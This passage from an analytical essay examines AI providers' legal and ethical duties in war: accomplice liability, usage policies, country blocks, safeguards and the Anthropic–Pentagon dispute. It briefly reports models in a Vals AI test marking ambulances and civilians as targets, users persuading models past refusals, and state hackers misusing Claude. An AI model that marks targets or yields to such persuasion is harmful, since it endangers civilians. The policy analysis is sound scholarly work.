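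*Contemporary accomplices* (Villar Orero, 2026), on the ICRC's law blog, raises the same question about suppliers of AI targeting systems. These suppliers are much more exposed than the maker of a chatbot because they know who their customer is and that the product will select people or buildings to attack. They may also keep updating it after reports of unlawful strikes, when they can no longer claim not to know how the customer is using it.

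A chatbot company starts without that knowledge but can acquire it. Claude refused when a user in the Central African Republic asked it to name people as militants. Imagine that a different model had complied, and that a manager read the conversations, understood that the security forces meant to murder the people named, and kept the account open because the customer paid well. If she did not want anyone to die, she would probably not meet the purpose requirement. Under the knowledge-based provision, a prosecutor could argue that she kept supplying a group whose intention she knew. She could also be liable under British law, where intending to assist a crime is enough, even if the accomplice is indifferent to whether it happens.

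Companies have an incentive not to look at what their users do, because managers who never look never learn anything that could incriminate them. The incentive is limited, since a manager who discovers that a customer is using the company's tools for murder can avoid liability by closing the account. Wilmshurst and colleagues recommend that technology companies set up robust procedures to find and reduce the risk of taking part in harmful operations.

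Executives can also be criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes. A UN tribunal convicted Ferdinand Nahimana partly because he had failed to stop staff at a Rwandan radio station from inciting the killing of Tutsi civilians. Under the Rome Statute, a civilian superior is liable if he knew of his subordinates' crimes, or consciously disregarded information about them, and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This could apply to a chief executive who ignored a report that an employee was helping an armed group select civilians for attack. The rule does not make him liable for customers' crimes, because he has no authority over customers beyond closing their accounts.

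### What the ICRC advises companies to do

Greipl and colleagues advise companies that provide digital services in a war to learn the law, work out how their services expose staff and customers to harm, and train employees whose work relates to the conflict. The ICRC gave similar advice in 2023. According to The Record's *Red Cross says tech companies should protect civilians during conflicts*, the ICRC also asked companies to monitor how customers use their products in wartime. It said that companies that go beyond their legal obligations, for example by voluntarily cutting off a country, should not disrupt health care or humanitarian work.

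Greipl and colleagues' most expensive recommendation is to separate the systems that serve armies from those that serve everyone else. They admit that this may not always be technically possible and that companies may resist the cost. Some of the work has to happen before a war starts. For an AI company, a separate military system could mean keeping costly chips idle in peacetime, while a shared system can use them for other customers. Separation also makes the military site easier to target, both legally and practically, and increases the danger to the people who work there.

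States arguably have the stronger duty, because they must take feasible precautions against the effects of attacks. Moffet and Travers compare putting military systems in a shared data centre with building a munitions factory in a residential area. When North Korea attacked South Korea's separate data centre for defence documents in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. Amazon makes self-contained modules for the US Department of Defense that can run separately from Amazon's civilian sites. Israel, by contrast, argues that commercial clouds give its forces capabilities that government data centres cannot match. Just Security suggests that armies which insist on sharing data centres with civilians should at least avoid buildings that hold health or banking data.

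It is not settled whether the duty to take precautions requires separating military from civilian computing, or how states and companies should divide that work. Separation also would not cover volunteers, because a company can move an army's computing to another building but cannot move the requests of users it cannot identify. Those requests will still run alongside everyone else's, which is tolerable only because such scattered use gives an enemy no lawful reason to bomb the building.

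## How a provider can decide whom and what to serve in a war

A company that hosts a model can decide whose requests to answer and how much help to give. In a war, its choices affect whether a civilian can get first aid instructions or help aiming at nearby soldiers. The leading companies have already made many of these choices in their usage policies, which list what customers may not do, and in their lists of supported countries.

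### The policies in force

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid "weapons development, procurement, or use" and require the company's approval for any national security, intelligence or law enforcement purpose. Users may not break into other people's systems, compile private information about people without authorisation, or imitate someone's face or voice in ways that could mislead. A volunteer who asks ChatGPT to help aim a mortar clearly breaks these rules, but it is much less clear whether she breaks them by asking what kind of truck is in a photograph.

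Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more specific. It prohibits software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement", fitting weapons to drones, denial-of-service attacks, interference with military bases, and fake personas that mislead people about who is speaking. It also prohibits tracking people without their consent, for example through facial recognition or battlefield management. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* applies this ban to agents. The current *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that follows changes to such documents.

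Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits facilitating violence, tracking people without their consent, and deceptive impersonation, but it does not mention weapons or armies. Google may make exceptions where substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harm.

Meta's Llama models are open-weight, so Meta relies on licence terms. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits military, warfare and espionage uses. The Chinese developer DeepSeek similarly banned military use in the licence for its earlier models. In January 2025, however, it released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that allows use for any purpose.

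The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google policies do not mention IHL, and their bans do not match the test for direct participation in hostilities. A volunteer who runs twenty fake accounts to spread propaganda breaks Anthropic's rules but keeps her protection from attack. If she asks a model which street some trucks are on and forwards the answer to an artillery battery waiting to fire, she loses that protection, though her question alone may not break any clear provider rule.

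Anthropic's ban on tracking people exempts journalism, unless the journalist uses the AI for a prohibited purpose. Since facial recognition is one of the prohibited examples, a reporter who wants to name a looter in a video can't be sure that the exemption covers her. A volunteer who does the same work for a prosecutor has an even weaker claim to the exemption, because it mentions legal research by courts and law enforcement agencies but not by private investigators.

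OpenAI and Anthropic make exceptions for governments. Anthropic may adapt its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers. OpenAI approves national security uses case by case, provided that people keep control over decisions to use force. An army can therefore get help that a volunteer on the same side can't. This is reasonable because the army has commanders, legal advisers and a duty to verify its targets, while the volunteer has no combatant immunity if the enemy captures her.

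A model may still do what its provider's usage policy bans. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) distinguishes rules for users from the policies by which developers shape a model's behaviour. Many developers, for example, train their models to be polite without forbidding users to produce rude text. In war, the model can be more permissive than the rules for users, since leading models usually marked targets when Vals AI asked them to.

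### Which countries the companies serve

The lists of supported countries matter as much as the policies. The table compares OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries*, Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* and Google's list for the Gemini API, the interface through which programmers use its models, all dating from between April and June 2026.

| Country or territory | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini API |
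|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Yes, "with certain exceptions" | Yes | Yes |
| Russia | No | No | No |
| Israel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Palestine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Iran | No | No | No |
| Syria | No | No | No |
| Yemen | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sudan | Yes | No | Yes |
| Myanmar | Yes | No | No |

In the war between Russia and Ukraine, all three companies serve only Ukraine. In the 2026 Iran war they served Americans and Israelis but not Iranians, so a woman in Tehran whose street had just been bombed could not officially ask any of the companies' models how to treat a burn. In wars inside a single country, such as those in Sudan and Myanmar, a company usually serves both sides or neither.

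Sanctions explain part of this pattern. The translation company DeepL blocks Russia, Belarus, Iran, Syria and the occupied regions of Ukraine, and its *Restricted Territories* (2025) gives compliance with sanctions and export controls as the reason. Such blocks can also exclude people unintentionally. When ChatGPT launched in late 2022, OpenAI did not offer it anywhere in Ukraine. Sundries' *OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Ukraine in order not to violate the sanctions* reports that a deputy minister, Oleksandr Bornyakov, said sanctions required OpenAI to block Crimea and the Russian-controlled east, but the company could not tell users there from other Ukrainians. Vice reported that Ukraine's digital minister appealed to OpenAI on Twitter to open the service. OpenAI cited only "conditions in certain countries".

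Companies also exclude customers for their own reasons. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred firms that are more than half owned by companies from unsupported regions, wherever those firms operate. Anthropic cited legal and security risks, and added that AI should serve "US and allied strategic interests".

Country blocks work badly against determined users. Anthropic's six weapons cases came from China, Russia and Yemen, where Claude is not available, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Anthropic also found a Russian-speaking group, which it links to the state hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, using Claude to attack Ukrainian government bodies and drone companies. The group took over the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. The block on Russia probably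 keeps out ordinary Russians with medical questions more effectively than it keeps out Russian intelligence.

### What the law leaves to the provider

Providers must obey sanctions, and their staff must not knowingly help anyone commit war crimes. Beyond that, providers are mostly free under the law to choose whom and what to serve. IHL does not require a company to serve civilians in a war zone or forbid it from helping an army hit a lawful target.

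Bruun and Goussac of SIPRI warn governments not to expect suppliers of military AI to ensure compliance with the law. They stress that IHL applies primarily to states and that compliance depends on who uses a system, where and how. The warning applies even more to a chatbot, whose developer did not design it for war and seldom knows who is using it.

Most of what a provider decides is therefore an ethical judgment. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, argue that developers of civilian AI bear some responsibility for wartime uses they could reasonably have foreseen, even if they never intended them. One of their replies to the objection that nobody blames a hammer manufacturer for what people do with hammers is that AI improves many other technologies at once. Aircraft technology lets a missile fly, for example, but it can't design the next missile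 or combine reports from several sensors. They also point out that AI companies already know about wartime uses. They think developers can reduce their responsibility by testing models for dangerous abilities, marking models so investigators can trace them, and monitoring and reporting use in conflicts.

The argument implies that providers have a duty to think about war, but not what they should refuse. If providers can foresee that some people will use a model to find targets, they can equally foresee that others will use it to stop bleeding or escape a besieged town. A company that withdraws the model is also responsible for taking that help away.

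### Place, side or act

A provider that has met its legal obligations can draw its own line by place, by side or by act.

A provider can decide by location, blocking users in the war zone. This is simple to run, because the provider needs to know only roughly where a user is and doesn't have to read her messages or judge what she is doing. It also stops some people near the front from using the model to aim weapons.

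Blocking a war zone does the most harm to the people in most danger. Some of them already rely on these tools for more than facts. Anthropic interviewed 80,000 people about what they expect from AI, and Dobrovolsky's *Why AI believes Crimea is Russian* describes one of them, a Ukrainian soldier who credited his "AI friends" with helping him not to give up. Blocking the zone also misses volunteers who work from elsewhere, since somebody in Lisbon can identify trucks in photographs from the front as easily as somebody in Kharkiv can.

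A provider that draws the line by side helps the party that is defending itself. Many people would find it wrong to treat an invader and its victim the same way, and revisionist just war theory supports that view. For example, a model that helps Ukrainians track a cruise missile may save a block of flats.

A provider that chose to help the defender in a war would have to decide which side that is, and both sides usually claim to be defending themselves. The rule would also be hard to apply consistently. On the face of it, Iran was the defender when the United States and Israel attacked it in February 2026, though both would no doubt dispute that. No American company would help Iranian spotters find American aircraft, and sanctions would forbid it anyway. In practice, a company that helps "the defender" is likely to help whichever side its own government favours. That policy may be defensible,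 but it would need a justification other than self-defence.

Defenders with a just cause can still attack unlawfully, for example by shelling a village. The provider also can't reliably tell which side a user is on. If it deliberately helped one side with attacks, its staff would find it harder to argue that their work has no belligerent nexus, though the other two parts of the test for direct participation would still usually protect them.

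A provider that draws the line by act refuses to help with a specific attack, whoever asks. It doesn't have to know whether the user is a soldier or a volunteer, Ukrainian or Russian. It can give first aid instructions to any user while refusing all requests for mortar coordinates. The test for direct participation in hostilities also depends on what a person does.

This approach has two serious weaknesses. The provider usually can't tell whether a question is part of an attack, and it also refuses people whose cause is just, such as a Ukrainian who wants help shooting down a drone on its way to a hospital. The refusal probably leads to few deaths, because dedicated systems such as ePPO already do that job better than a public chatbot could, and a government can contract for more help. It could lead to more deaths in a country whose government has neither a dedicated system nor such a contract.

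Even so, the act seems the best basis for a general rule. Such a rule keeps lifesaving help available to both sides and avoids drawing civilians into attacks that would make them lose their protection. This is an ethical judgment, because the law would also permit the other two approaches. Companies still have to observe sanctions, but they can ask governments for exemptions to give medical and safety information to civilians in places such as Iran.

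### One user near the front

Suppose a woman in a town ten kilometres from the front uses a hosted model on her phone. The provider doesn't know whether she is a civilian, but the table assumes she is. Its second column describes her position under IHL, and the third gives an ethical judgment about what the provider should do.

| She asks for | Her position under IHL | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
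| A safe route out of town | Protected | Help, and tell her how old its information is |
| First aid | Protected, even if the patient is a soldier | Help fully |
| A translation of a warning leaflet | Protected | Translate everything and point out unclear words |
| Help recognising a mine so that she can avoid it | Protected | Help her keep away, but not move or disarm it |
| A description of a military convoy | Depends on what she does with it | Explain the danger, but do not locate the convoy |
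| Targets marked in a picture for an attack | Probably a direct participant | Refuse |

A safe route depends on where the soldiers are, so the answer could also help someone who is looking for them. The model can avoid most of this problem by telling her to stay away from the bridge without saying which unit is holding it. It should also refer her to the official evacuation notices, since its own information may be days old.

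First aid is the easiest case. The First Geneva Convention prohibits punishing anyone for nursing the wounded, including wounded soldiers of either side. A model that asked whether the patient was a fighter before explaining how to tie a tourniquet would delay treatment that may be urgent.

International humanitarian law requires attackers to give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. A warning leaflet is of little use to a civilian who can't read its language, so a good translation helps make the warning effective. The model should keep every time and place name exactly as printed and tell the civilian to check the leaflet against another source in case it is forged.

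If a model mistakes a mine for a toy, she may be killed, while the opposite mistake only makes her take a detour. The model should therefore never confirm that an object is harmless. It can tell her to stop, go back the way she came and report the place to a demining service. Refusing to explain how to disarm the mine mainly protects her. A civilian who clears the enemy's mines for an advancing army can also become a direct participant in hostilities.

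The request about the convoy is the hardest, because the same picture could go to her family, a reporting app or an artillery battery. Asking her what she wants it for would help little, since anyone can say it is for family. It is more useful to consider what she needs to stay safe. If she can see the trucks, she already knows where they are and loses little if the model won't locate them. Someone who needs a model to find the trucks is usually too far away to be in immediate danger from them. The model can still tell her that the vehicles are military, that they may attract fire, and that soldiers have shot people for photographing them.

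Journalists and investigators are the main exception. They often need to locate a picture exactly to check whether a report of an attack is true. Most of their pictures are days or months old, and locating an old picture seldom helps anyone fire at what it shows. A provider could therefore help more freely when a picture is clearly old. Users can lie about dates, but a destroyed building or a published news report is good evidence of a picture's age.

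The model should refuse to mark targets for an attack or correct a battery's fire, even if the user really is a soldier. Soldiers have their own systems and chain of command for this work, and a public chatbot is part of neither. The models in Vals AI's test also often marked ambulances and civilians as targets.

The provider also has to look at the conversation as a whole. Someone can ask what a vehicle is, then how far it is from a certain bridge, then how to convert the distance into map coordinates, and each question will look innocent by itself.

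### Safeguards and what they cost

Having the model refuse requests takes the least staff time, because no employee has to read the conversation. However, a model trained to refuse more often may also refuse the woman who asks about the mine. Training it to give partial answers, as in the convoy case, should reduce such refusals.

A separate filter works even when a user has persuaded the model to help. Filters tend to be blunt because they detect dangerous subjects but can't detect what the user intends. One that screens for explosives could easily block a question about avoiding a mine, or a translation of an intercepted call in which soldiers admit to a killing. Anthropic acknowledges that a block does not by itself mean the user broke the rules. It also lets verified cybersecurity and life sciences researchers apply for adjusted safeguards.

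Providers could offer similar access to newsrooms and war crimes investigators, but they would then hold a list of people whom several governments would like to identify. The Russian group that Anthropic found stole email from a national prosecutor's office, so an attempt to steal such a list is plausible. Providers that do this should verify each organisation without storing the names of its staff.

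A provider could also warn a user that an act may cause her to lose her protection. Unlike the notices proposed for reporting apps, a chatbot's warning could appear only when relevant, such as when a user asks how to send a convoy's position to an army. People ignore warnings that appear too often. The warning would also have to be accurate and brief. An enemy that captures her phone could use the warning as evidence that she knew what she was doing.

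Children need stricter limits. Google requires users of the Gemini API to be at least 18. OpenAI's policy has a long section on protecting minors, but it does not cover minors helping an army. IHL requires the warring parties to keep children out of the fighting, so a provider that does the same is making an ethical choice. If a user may be a child, the model should still explain first aid and safe routes but decline the doubtful convoy requests. Checking everyone's identity documents would be a more reliable way to establish age, but it would exclude refugees who have lost their papers.

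Anthropic already asks some users for an identity document, for instance after suspicious activity, and the Ukrainian outlet dev.ua reports that this has raised privacy concerns. But a passport doesn't show whether its holder is a soldier or how they will use a set of coordinates. The checks can still make it harder for a banned group to return under new names, unless it uses stolen access keys, as the hacker who attacked European political parties did.

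Anthropic also shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". Trusilo and Danks want governments to set up formal channels for such reports, with industry and civil society taking part. If a user is planning to massacre civilians, a report may be the only way to stop it. In a war, however, the authorities often belong to one of the warring parties. If a provider finds a missile cell and an employee sends its location to an air force preparing to bomb it, she is supplying information for a specific attack and could lose her own protection. A report that lets other companies close the cell's accounts does not carry this risk.

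The least visible risk comes from stored conversations. Ukraine advises e-Enemy users to delete what they have sent, which is harder to do with a hosted model. A user may delete a picture from her phone but forget that it is still in her chat history, where a soldier who makes her unlock the phone can find it. Even an innocent question about a convoy may look like spying to that soldier.

Trusilo and Danks dismiss privacy objections to monitoring, arguing that companies already make money from users' data. That reply may work for customers in peacetime, but near the front, a loss of privacy can endanger the user's life. Monitoring also requires records, as would Saito and colleagues' proposal to log what people tell their agents to do.

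Providers can ease this conflict by keeping records that the user's phone does not show. They could let users in war zones chat without a visible history, delete everything with one tap and sign the phone out from another device. They could also keep a copy on their servers for a published period to detect misuse. A captor who holds only the phone could not read that copy, but a court or a hacker might still obtain it, so the period should be as short as detection allows.

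### Open-weight models

A provider can choose whom it officially allows to use an open-weight model, but its policy does not control what people do with the model on their own machines. Meta banned military use of Llama, yet researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of them under the Chinese army's main research body, built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on an early version of it, according to TweakTown's 2024 summary of a Reuters report. Meta then opened Llama to American national security agencies and their contractors, as TechRadar's *Meta is letting the US military use its Llama AI model* describes.

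A hosted provider's refusal has less effect on easy tasks, such as recognising a common tank, because a volunteer can turn to an open-weight model. For harder tasks, the strongest hosted models are still ahead, and volunteers often have to use the largest open-weight models through a hosting company, which can also refuse.

Open-weight models also have advantages for civilians. A small one can run on a phone and explain how to treat a wound, even when the mobile network is down or the large providers don't serve the country. Its provider holds no record of the conversation, though the phone may. But nobody can add a warning to copies that people have already downloaded.

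Trusilo and Danks propose that developers hide a watermark in the numbers that make up a model, as a pattern that identifies the model's origin. If investigators later captured a weapon or computer containing the model, they could trace the model to its developer. The developer could then learn how people misuse its models, but the watermark would not prevent an attack.

### When a government rejects the limits

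A provider's own government may also object to its limits, as Anthropic's has. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), the dispute began when the company asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of military contracts.

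Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The appeals court found "ample support" for the designation, and one of the three judges dissented (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

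On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. An army that relies on a hosted model has reason to worry that the supplier could change it or switch it off in the middle of a war, as Microsoft did with cloud services used by Israel's Unit 8200. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Both concerns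 are reasonable, and the second matters to any provider that wants to apply the same rule to every customer.

The Pentagon has nevertheless accepted some limits from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, which says their agreement bars mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions and directing autonomous weapons. This suggests that the dispute with Anthropic may be at least partly about who enforces the limits.

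The appeals court's ruling concerns what the Pentagon may exclude from its supply chain. It does not require a company to help an army or affect the rules for the public. A provider still runs little legal risk by refusing a volunteer's request to mark a target, but if the ruling stands, a provider that refuses the Pentagon could lose its military business.
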